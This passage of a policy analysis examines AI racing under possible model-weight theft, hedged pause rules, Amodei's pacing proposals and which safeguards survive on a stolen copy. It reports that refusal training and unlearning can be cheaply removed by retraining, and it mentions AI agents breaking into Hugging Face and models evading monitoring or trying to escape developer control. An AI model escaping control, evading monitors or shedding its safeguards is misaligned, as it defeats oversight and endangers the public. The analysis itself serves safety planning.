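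They illustrate the model with cases in which a state misjudged its position. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Four years later the United States had more than 1,000. This mistake is the reverse of an unnoticed theft, since the leader thought it was behind. Leaders who suspect a theft without proof should keep in mind how expensive a false alarm can be.

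South Africa's position was closer to that of a secret thief. It built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990, but it set off no race because other countries did not know how far it had progressed. Emery-Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that hidden parity can be calmer than open parity. The comparison is limited because South Africa's bombs did not threaten either superpower's position, and a stolen AI model might.

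In an extension of their model, the loser of the race also tests the technology, so its carelessness adds to the danger. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with the other. This matters after a theft because the thief can test a powerful AI model it would otherwise have lacked.

### The front-runner's chance of winning

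Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked when two states would choose a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all economically relevant work. Each state either races or pauses. If both pause, the front-runner's chance of eventually winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the capability gap and σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build the technology. The chance is one half when there is no gap and approaches 1 as the gap grows relative to the uncertainty.

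If the gap is twice the uncertainty (Δ/σ = 2), the front-runner has a 0.88 chance of winning. An unnoticed theft that closes the whole gap cuts this to 0.50. A leader that allows for a 30% chance of theft estimates its chance as 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.77. Like the 3.2 months, 0.77 is an average of two cases and is not the leader's chance in either. A leader whose actual chance was 0.77 would have a gap of about 1.2 times the uncertainty, and might sensibly plan to protect that moderate lead. But the leader in this example has either a gap of twice the uncertainty or no gap at all.

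The figure of 0.50 is also too pessimistic for most thefts. Besides research progress, Roussel and colleagues include computing power and national income in the gap, and a thief cannot copy those two. If they make up half of the gap, the theft leaves Δ/σ = 1, the leader's chance is 0.73, and the average at a 30% chance of theft is 0.84.

### Hidden progress

A rival can be further ahead than it looks if it has stolen a model or developed one in private. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies the second case in a model of two firms that choose how fast to develop at every moment, up to a maximum speed of 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and institutional preparation, rises at a constant speed *g*. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that ends all their profits.

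If this risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, they may either race or keep pace with the threshold, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. The boundaries between these cases depend on how strongly a firm's profits respond to its own progress and to its rival's, and faster safety progress moves both boundaries in favour of pacing.

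The paper then supposes that each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, when a new model goes on sale. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds up a lead equal to the delay multiplied by 1 − *g*. If the delay is six months and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the lead is three months before the other firm can react. At intermediate risk, pacing therefore holds only if the delay is short enough. At low risk, pacing fails whatever the delay, and at high enough risk it can last however long the delay is.

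A theft can be worse than secret racing, because a thief closes the whole gap at once and may never put the model on sale, whereas a secret racer gains ground gradually and only until its next model goes on sale.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that slow detection also does damage in an earlier model, where a firm that stops developing can never start again. If firms learn too late that the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Both firms can also race until disaster if each thinks it too likely that the other is irrational and will never stop. Only the most advanced firm's level affects the danger in this model, so a theft adds no risk directly, but it could add some by making each firm more suspicious of the other.

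### A leader that is wrong about its lead

None of these models covers a leader that is mistaken about its own lead. Their players may lack information, but they know they lack it and assign the right probabilities to what they cannot see. Roussel and colleagues leave uncertainty about the size of the gap to future work, and expect it to make a moratorium easier to sustain. *Racing to Ruin* does include a firm with a persistent false belief, but the belief is that its rival is about to stop. The paper uses this firm to calculate how far the race can go.

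Planners can adapt the models by having the leader choose based on the gap it believes in, then calculating the result from the true gap. The two examples below are adaptations of this kind and do not appear in the original papers.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when *e* = 1, a leader that believes it is 0.6 ahead sets its safety at 0.6. A rival that has drawn level by secretly stealing the leader's AI model needs only slightly less safety to win, so it chooses just under 0.6 and wins for certain. The chance of disaster is still about 40%, as it would have been without the theft. If the leader had discovered the theft, both teams would have known they were level and cut their safety to zero, making disaster certain. This result is extreme because the model leaves out luck and lets the leader respond only by taking fewer precautions. A real leader could also negotiate or improve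 its security.

In the moratorium model's most hostile setting, the winner gets everything, σ is 0.1 and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A leader that believes Δ/σ = 2 will pause even if its rival races, provided it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.35 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If it knew the rival had caught up, it would pause against a racing rival only if it thought a catastrophe would be at least 8.9 times as bad.

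Suppose both sides put the figure at 1.5. The leader pauses and the rival races, whether or not it has a copy. The leader thinks its chance of winning is 0.62, but if the rival has secretly caught up, the leader's real chance is 0.18. Now suppose both sides put the figure at 3. The leader pauses again, and a rival without a copy still races, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. A rival with a copy pauses, because it has an even chance of winning safely and does not want to risk a catastrophe. The leader's chance of winning is then 0.50, and the risk of catastrophe falls from about 6% to zero.

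A theft can therefore make the thief more cautious, if it is afraid enough of a catastrophe and knows that the leader has paused. I would not build a plan on this, because both sides would have to share the same fear, and each side makes only one decision in the model. But planners should ask what a thief would want once it had caught up, rather than assume that it would race.

### Does weak security make racing worse?

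Planners disagree about how a race changes when theft is easy. Some think easy theft removes the slack a leader could have used for safety. Others think it makes winning less attractive, which reduces the incentive to race.

Jordan presents the second view in *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, arguing that if stealing models were impossible, whoever first built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task as well as a human, could dominate everyone else. That would be a huge incentive to race. If anyone could steal the result, hardly any company or country would pay to develop it. The real world is in between, and each improvement in security makes racing a little more appealing. Jordan admits to being confused about the question.

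In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also doubt that a small lead would let a country dominate others, and they think a large lead is hard to keep when a well-resourced state can steal the weights. They place AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level security scale and do not expect them to reach the top levels soon.

Their payoff table shows why this could matter. A country gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. Racing is then better whatever the other side does. If the threat of theft lowers the reward for racing alone from 4 to 2.5, holding back becomes the best response to a rival that holds back. The numbers only rank the outcomes, and the reduction to 2.5 is invented. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, found a similar effect in a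 different setting. If firms promise to give away part of any enormous profits, they have less to gain from beating each other, and in Armstrong and his co-authors' model this has the same effect as lower enmity. With *e* = 1, a front-runner with a lead of 0.4 sets its safety at 0.4. If the firms pledge half the prize to causes they value as much as their own profit, it raises its safety to 0.8.

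There are good replies to this. AI companies have spent enormous sums while their security was at level two or three, so weak security has not deterred them so far, though better security might have led them to spend even more. A smaller prize may not stop a race either. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A windfall pledge also differs from theft because it shares the profits without spreading dangerous models.

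Suppose the leader needs eight months at full speed to build a decisively better model, while its rival needs at least twelve months to match the leader's current model and at least six more to build the better one. The leader can then use ten months of slack for caution and still be sure of finishing first. If the rival steals the current model, it could finish in as little as six months, and the leader cannot be sure of winning even if it takes no precautions. The rival may well need far longer, especially if it has a fifth of the leader's chips, but a frightened government will plan for the worst case.

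Both sides may take more risks after a theft. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. It finds that when the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Theft is a quick way to catch up. For the leader, some evidence comes from an experiment with human participants, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Unsafe choices earned participants more at once and moved them through the race faster, but made a setback more likely if they won or tied. As the title indicates, falling behind led participants to make these choices. The setback harmed only the participant who had taken the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about dangers that everyone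 shares.

Stealing a rival's model makes a country less afraid but also more capable, because it can run the model. Defenders of weak security emphasize the reduced fear. They argue that a country that cannot see inside its rival's laboratories may assume the worst and speed up, as the United States did in the missile race, while one that has stolen the rival's model knows exactly how good it is. But a spy who counts missiles does not acquire any, and the leader learns nothing when its model is stolen. A rival can also be allowed to test a model without being given the weights.

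Timing makes weak security look even worse. A leader may well lose a model while its security is poor and then lock down its later ones. The rival then has a copy to work from but cannot steal the next model, so it has a strong incentive to build its own quickly, and the leader has a strong incentive to stay ahead. The leader would have had more time and a better bargaining position if it had tightened its security before building the stolen model.

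The case for strong security seems better, at least for a leader that intends to use its lead for safety. The argument from a smaller prize holds only if countries and companies expect theft before they decide how much to invest. An unnoticed theft cannot discourage a leader that does not expect one, and it can frighten the leader into racing only if the leader finds out. The facilitators of the race simulations described earlier think that poor security leading to a major theft is one of the most likely triggers of open war late in an AI race, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues include nuclear war in this. A plan that counts only the months lost would leave out the risk of war.

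## Writing pause conditions that do not assume a lead

A leader that cannot tell whether a rival has copied its model still has to decide in advance when it will stop, for how long, and on what terms it will start again. A hedged pause condition is a rule for slowing or stopping development that gives an acceptable result whether or not a rival has the model. The rule has drawbacks in both cases, but it does not require the leader to guess correctly whether the model was copied.

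### The parts of a pause rule

A pause rule must specify what triggers the pause, how long it lasts, which work stops, what allows work to resume, and what happens if the leader discovers a theft during the pause. The wordings in the middle column of the table work only if the leader really is ahead.

| Part | Lead-dependent wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "We will pause for testing while we are six months ahead" | "We will pause when one of our models can do a month of research unaided" |
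| Length | "Three months, which is half our lead" | "Until the model passes these tests, and at most 90 days" |
| Scope | "All work on advanced models" | "Training larger models and research on new capabilities; security work goes on" |
| Resuming | "When a rival comes within two months of us" | "After 90 days at the latest, unless inspectors confirm that the other side has stopped too" |
| Theft discovered midway | "The pause ends" | "We finish the tests, report the theft and reconsider our speed" |

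The leader can see its own test results but not its lead, so the trigger should refer to the tests. A trigger that mentions the lead also gives anyone who dislikes the pause a way out, because they can always argue that the lead has shrunk. However, a trigger based only on tests also stops a company that is openly in second place, and its staff will reasonably ask what good that does. The pause therefore has to be short and narrow enough that the company loses little by it.

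To set the length of a pause with the gap arithmetic, planners assume that a rival copied the model yesterday, decide how far behind they could bear to fall, and divide that by the rival's speed relative to the leader's. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory has roughly 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and thinks this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally good models. A thief with a current copy would have an equally good model, so it would work at about 53% of the leader's speed. A planner who could bear being six weeks behind might then stop for a little under three months, so 90 days is about right. If the rival works at 90% of the leader's speed, perhaps because China has pooled its laboratories' chips, the leader would be six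 weeks behind after about 50 days.

A pause rule should treat a model that has not passed its safety tests separately from the company's other work. A time limit on holding back that model would be reckless, and the company can keep it off the market and out of its own research for as long as the tests take. The company cannot pause everything else for that long, because a rival with a copy of the model gains ground every month. A rule that stops "all work" also idles the people who look for intruders.

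A pause usually ends when a rival comes too close, but that condition never takes effect after an unnoticed theft, so the pause also needs a calendar limit. Extending the pause past that limit is justified only if the rival is confirmed to have stopped too, because the leader then loses nothing by waiting. How to confirm this is a question for the design of agreements.

If discovering a theft automatically ends the pause, the company drops its precautions just when someone else may be running the same model. The rule also gives employees who want to race an incentive to find signs of a break-in. Ignoring the discovery would be foolish too, because the company can use what it learned, such as when the model was copied and who probably did it, to re-estimate the rival's speed and choose its own.

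### Amodei's proposals

The best-known proposals for slowing down come from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which he published in September 2026, gives two reasons for them. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face had persuaded him that a more capable but no better behaved group of agents could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. By pacing he means giving companies enough time to align their models (make them reliably do what their developers intend) and safeguard them, with outsiders confirming that they have done so. He does not mean halting training.

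His plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China.

The evaluators' work does not depend on a lead. They can check a company's training methods equally well whether or not somebody has stolen a copy of its model, and they may find signs of a break-in, but they cannot control what the thief does.

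Limits among democracies do depend on the lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports Amodei's condition that democracies can slow down only by the amount of the lead their companies hold over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If a theft has secretly shortened the lead, American companies will slow down for too long. The condition is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's hope that slowing down might buy "even an extra year or two" for alignment. Estimates of the lead run to six or nine months, so most of that time would have to come from holding China back or from a deal.

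Bauschard asks what it means to lead: in which capabilities, by how much, and for how long. Defining the lead in terms of compute would remove much of the weakness, because a thief cannot copy chips. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic says democracies have a substantial lead in compute, which it considers the most important ingredient. But a lead in chips does not convert directly into months of permitted delay, so the pause condition would need rewriting, for example as a minimum research speed relative to the rival's.

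The step towards China contains elements of both kinds. Amodei wants Washington to keep export controls in place while it negotiates. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he asked it not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to act against smuggling and the use of data centres abroad. These measures still help after a theft, because they limit what the thief can do with its copy. They also make negotiation harder. An expert quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) called Amodei's language about China "hostile" and "groundless".

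### The November outline

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* followed in November and proposed five principles for an American law. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and would pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first.

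Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes a speed limit that would bar a company that has trained a significantly more capable model from using it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend this waiting period substantially. The government could also block the release, internal use or training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

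Risk assessments and outside tests find the same faults whoever else has the model, but a waiting period could cause the model's owner to fall behind. Suppose a rival copies the new model on the day its owner finishes training it. The rival can use it for research at once, while the owner has to keep using its previous model for two or three months. The owner falls behind if the better model makes up for the rival's shortage of chips. Parrack estimates that this happens only if the new model makes research more than about 1.9 times as fast as the old one did. An ordinary upgrade probably would not speed up research that much, but a model that automates most of the research might, and the wait is meant for models of that kind. The agency's freedom to lengthen the wait therefore needs its own limit, or a condition that China is waiting too.

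Two sets of calculations estimate the delay using models from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Lifland, who works there, assumes that every company applies the wait to each small improvement from January 2027. A wait of 60 to 90 days would then delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence by about four months. The delay exceeds 60 days because the wait recurs with each new model, but it is limited because researchers keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly behind.

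This also means the owner loses fairly little by waiting after a theft, but the measure with the smallest loss to the owner also gives the least time for safety work.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Gould and Bostock estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks this is absurdly little, and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Two weeks would slow development very little, but it may be more useful as practice. This is roughly Lifland's view, because a company that has never kept a powerful model out of its own research does not know what that involves.

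Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will use the time to protect the new model's weights better and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. This is a good condition for resuming because it depends on the company's own progress, but it sets no maximum length for the pause. Amodei judged the effect of the delay by comparing Anthropic with American companies that are "rarely more than a few months apart", which leaves out anyone holding a stolen copy. Still, the company's research continues, and Lifland estimates from modelling that the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, perhaps slightly more, so it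 is very unlikely to let a thief win the race.

According to the summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers worries about China by arguing that America has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three bills on chip controls. If the advantage is in chips, his argument still holds if a model is stolen, but if the advantage is a better model, the claim may already be false.

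### Stopping together

In July 2026, before Amodei's essays, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,100 people have signed it. According to its central sentence, which Reece (2026) quotes, the world may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security and strengthen oversight. The signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for this. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz's account of the debate that followed, describes people arguing over when it would be wise to slow down and whether to prepare at all.

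A government can work out how to measure and limit AI research whether it is ahead, behind or mistaken about its position. Applying those methods unilaterally may well require a lead, which is the argument for applying them jointly with other governments.

Anthropic had made that case in June in a report called *When AI Builds Itself*. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) explains the company's view that a laboratory pausing alone would achieve much less because its competitors would pass it. Anthropic proposed that well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop at the same time, under the same conditions, with effective checks.

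A synchronised pause copes with a secret theft better than any other kind of pause. If the rival stops too, the gap stays the same, whatever its size, so a leader that wrongly thinks it is six months ahead loses no ground by pausing. But the agreement must limit research with AI as well as training. A country that has stolen a finished model may have no large training run to stop, and could honestly promise to start none while thousands of copies of the model do its research.

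The Fudan analysts doubt that such a pause is practical. They argue that companies can train models unseen in private data centres, that thousands of smaller developers would remain outside any agreement, and that AI might advance several generations while diplomats negotiated. Their comparison with missile treaties is fair, but their objection about small developers seems weaker, since the most capable models need more chips than a start-up can hide or afford.

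Whether China would agree to a pause is a separate problem. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress. A rival that has secretly drawn level through an unnoticed theft might accept a freeze it would otherwise refuse, while the leader would wrongly believe it had preserved its advantage. This result is tolerable for safety but fragile, because the leader may behave quite differently when it finds out.

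The US and Chinese governments have agreed on little so far. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Donald Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" after meeting Xi Jinping in November. Days earlier, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, had published a warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, though the warning did not include a call to slow down.

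Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, without waiting for an agreement, partly to show China that America is serious. America would then try hard to negotiate. If that fails, he thinks development should resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. That last condition needs rewording, because a country cannot adjust its speed to a rival's progress that it cannot see. It could instead base its speed on an estimate of the rival's chips and assume that the rival has the best American model. The opening pause also needs a time limit, in case China already has that model.

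### Securing the weights first

Some writers would put security before all other conditions. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that it makes no sense to let American laboratories advance the frontier until they can withstand hackers working for a state. The laboratories say they must race to stay ahead of China, but they are easy to break into. In July a security start-up, Hacktron, got into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts. If a state stole an AI that could do research better than people, America would lose its lead just when it had planned to use that lead to work on safety. Parrack comes close to this view, calling the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can take most of it overnight. He counts time to secure the laboratories among the main benefits of pacing.

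A strength of the argument as a pause rule is that the trigger is the state of the company's own defences, and the company uses the pause to make the next theft less likely. Better security protects later models, but it cannot recall a copy that a rival already has.

Suppose a rival stole the leader's current model a month ago and has worked at 53% of the leader's speed since. Unaware of the theft, the leader pauses for four months to secure its systems. By the end of the pause, the rival has made about 2.7 months of progress at the leader's pace since the theft, and the leader has made one month, so the leader is about seven weeks behind. The leader then gains roughly half a month on the rival every month, and the rival can no longer steal newer models. If the leader had kept working with its network open, an intruder could have taken each new model as it appeared, and the leader would never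 have built a lasting lead. A short pause to secure the weights is therefore worthwhile even if one model has already been stolen.

Bengio and colleagues, however, expect some remedies against the strongest attackers to take years. At the same speeds, a leader that stopped completely for two years would end up about a year behind a thief it had never noticed. The strict form of "secure first" therefore depends on the lead more than its supporters think.

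A narrower pause avoids most of these problems. The company continues research on its existing models but trains no new ones until the machines that will hold the weights meet a stated security standard, so it stops creating more valuable models for others to steal. Anthropic's six-week delay is a mild version. Constantin also reports that Anthropic has repaired over 18,000 security flaws that it found in its own systems. This is useful work, but fixing a flaw does not establish whether anyone had already exploited it, so the work should include searching old access records for earlier intruders.

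### Two opposite mistakes

A pause that assumes the company is ahead can let a careless rival take the lead. It is also a mistake to treat possible theft as a permanent reason not to pause. Nobody can prove that no stolen copy exists, so a company under commercial pressure can always say that its model may have been stolen and that slowing down is too risky. Every plan would then lead to racing.

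A pause rule that already allows for a lost lead removes most of the excuse for ending a pause early. If a company chose its 90-day limit by assuming that a rival had copied its model the day before, the limit already accounts for theft, so a rumour of a break-in is no reason to stop sooner. Only new facts about the rival's speed should change the limit, such as a discovery that the rival has far more chips than anyone thought.

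Anyone who claims that a theft has occurred should also have to put the claim in writing, with a date and the evidence, and convince someone who is not responsible for sales. The embedded evaluators are well placed to judge the claim. This requirement is needed because the people best able to raise an alarm are often those who would gain most from cancelling the pause.

### A gift to China?

Critics of Amodei's plan think any slowdown is a mistake. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks the plan endangers both ways of winning the race, which are supplying the open-weight model that everyone else builds on and reaching superintelligence first. Inspection and recall are impossible for a model anyone can download, and China already leads the market for such models, with three billion downloads of its Qwen model in six months. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger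 that matters most?*, a Washington Post column, adds that falling behind may be permanent. When the Soviet Union pulled ahead in missiles, America could build more of them, but Thiessen, following the defence executive Chris Brose, argues that with AI that improves itself, the country in front keeps moving faster.

The critics' best point is that a lost lead could be permanent, and they are right under some conditions. The former leader never catches up if a rival's better model makes up for its having fewer chips. By Parrack's figures, the rival's model would have to be about 1.9 times as useful for research, so a lag of a few weeks should be recoverable, but a lag of a year near full automation might not be.

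Like pausing, racing can help a rival. A country that speeds up while its laboratories are easy to rob also speeds up its rival, but the critics consider only the downside of slowing down. Parrack adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. An American laboratory could match Chinese research speed with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and running models across the economy. Careful work may be no slower overall, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. All this depends on export controls holding, so a planner who relies on it should keep monitoring how many chips reach China.

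Others accept part of the criticism. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to stop and later resume from a worse position, but not to choose a speed based on how secure and resilient society is. Hal Brands, in the AEI commentary *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), says an American slowdown has to come with serious efforts to secure Chinese restraint. Bauschard worries that if Chinese leaders think an overwhelming American lead is about to become permanent, they may act against Taiwan or sabotage American laboratories before it does.

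The critics have a strong case against a long, open-ended pause by America alone, but a much weaker one against a short pause or a slower pace that still exceeds the rival's.

### A sample clause

The clause below is a drafting example, and no company uses it. A planner should replace its numbers, above all the 90 days.

Under a pause policy that does not assume a lead, the company pauses when one of its models, in tests that outside evaluators observe, completes a month of research unaided or evades its monitoring, whatever the company estimates its rivals' positions to be. During the pause, it trains no larger model and does no research aimed at greater capability, but it continues to work on security, alignment and the repair of flaws, and to run services on earlier models. The pause ends when the model passes the listed tests or after 90 days, whichever comes first. The company may renew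 it for another 90 days only if inspectors confirm that the rivals named in the policy's annex have stopped the same work. If the 90 days run out first, the company resumes research with its earlier models and keeps the tested model out of research and off the market until it passes. If the head of security and the outside evaluators find in writing that someone has copied the weights, the company informs the government within three days and may resume research at once under the same restrictions. Suspicion without a written finding does not change these terms, and even a written finding does not remove any test.

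The table shows how the clause works in the four situations a leader can be in. It assumes the pause lasts the full 90 days unless the company ends it early. An ordinary rival starts six months behind and works at 25% of the leader's speed, while a rival with a current copy works at 53%.

| Situation | What the company does | Where it stands afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | Pauses and tests | About five months ahead |
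| Known loss | Tests the model, tells the government and moves to part 4 | Roughly level at first, then slowly ahead |
| Suspected loss | Pauses as planned and searches for the intruder | About five months ahead or seven weeks behind |
| Unnoticed theft | Pauses and tests | About seven weeks behind |

In the last case the company recovers the seven weeks in a little over three months if the model passes its tests and returns to research. If the model keeps failing, the company has to catch up using earlier models, which takes longer. It may never catch up if the new model is more than about 1.9 times as useful for research as the old one. A planner who expects a jump of that size should shorten the pause or seek a mutual stop before the model exists.

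Part 4 is the hardest to defend. It allows a company to start building a successor to a model that has not passed its safety tests, because of a theft that may not have happened. If the tests show that the model has been trying to escape its developers' control, resuming could well be worse than falling behind. A planner who thinks so can delete the 90-day limit, but should then note beside the clause that it works only if no rival can overtake the company during the pause.

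## Choosing safeguards that still work on a copied model

A pause gives the owner time to make its model safer, but that work improves only the owner's version. A rival that copied the weights beforehand still has the old model, protected only by the safeguards contained in the copied file.

Many safeguards run on the owner's servers alongside the model, such as filters that check questions and answers, identity checks on customers, and monitoring of how people use the service. A thief who copies the weights gets none of these. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the owner trained the model to behave in a certain way or kept dangerous material out of the training data. They are copied with the weights and last until someone trains them away. The owner can also tie the weights to hardware, so that they run only on approved chips. Checks in the outside world, such as screening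 orders for custom-made DNA, work the same way whichever model a would-be attacker has used.

### One model, two products

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want Mythos for cyber defence or medical research must apply through a verification programme (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards.

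Anthropic's June announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that use classifiers, programs that sort requests into categories. When they block a question on certain topics, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in Fable's place. This happens in under 5% of sessions on average, and sometimes to harmless questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 says the classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses because the company wants a wide safety margin.

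Someone who stole the weights would have the model underneath both products. No classifier would pass the hard questions to Opus, and Anthropic would have no record of use and no account to close. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what the owner of a hosted model can do about misuse: monitor it, limit the rate of requests, investigate, revoke access, update the safeguards and withdraw the model. The owner loses all of these powers over a copy it does not host.

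The copy would do slightly better than the public product at some ordinary work. Using Anthropic's figures, paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

At first the copy would probably refuse some dangerous requests, because developers train chat models to refuse them, but the underlying model is capable. Anthropic judged that version 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. For version 5.2, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's tests with expert teams, who had 16 hours for a task. Of the 16 people working on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have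 finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how new its ideas were. A thief with expert staff would save a lot of time, but these results are not evidence that it would get a workable plan.

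Server safeguards are still worth having, because they apply to everyone except the thief and the owner can adjust them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Server safeguards clearly count as denial reliance in the check described earlier.

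An owner judging what a stolen copy could do should not count on filters or refusal training, because a thief can remove both. It should test the model with the filters off and the refusals trained away. Few developers report such tests, even for models they release to the public. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported deliberately retraining it for harmful uses before release.

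### Refusal training

To teach a model to refuse, a developer shows it dangerous requests paired with refusals and adjusts the weights until it refuses similar requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Someone who has the weights can reverse the change with a little more training.

Toh and Jain collect published results on what it takes to remove a model's safety training. One group undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model from 2023, for under $200 of computing, and another needed only about a hundred examples. Even harmless further training can weaken refusals, so a thief that adapted a copy to its own language or software might remove some of them by accident.

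In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. For each model and method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. They scored the tampered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means full, specific and convincing help. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering, including five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had hardened against it.

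The limit on lost ability makes the result hard to dismiss, because clumsy tampering can leave a model that agrees to everything but does little well. These models are much smaller than the one behind Fable and Mythos, and a larger model costs more to retrain, but a state that has stolen such a model can afford a few thousand dollars.

### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Unlearning is further training that tries to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. In RMU, one leading method, the developer trains the model so that text on the forbidden subject produces near-random internal activity, while activity on other subjects stays the same.

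Knowledge removed by unlearning tends to come back. According to the review of earlier work in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026), prompting, retraining on the subject and even unrelated further training can restore it. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods also failed when the researchers compressed the model, storing each weight at a lower precision of four bits to save memory. A thief short of chips might well compress its copy for the same reason and restore the knowledge unintentionally. The study's own method did better on multiple-choice tests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but its developers do not call it a complete solution.

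*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) presents a method designed to withstand retraining, but warns against treating unlearning as a full guarantee. It recommends combining the method with audits, access controls and monitoring. This is sensible for a hosted model, but the owner cannot control access to a stolen copy or monitor it.

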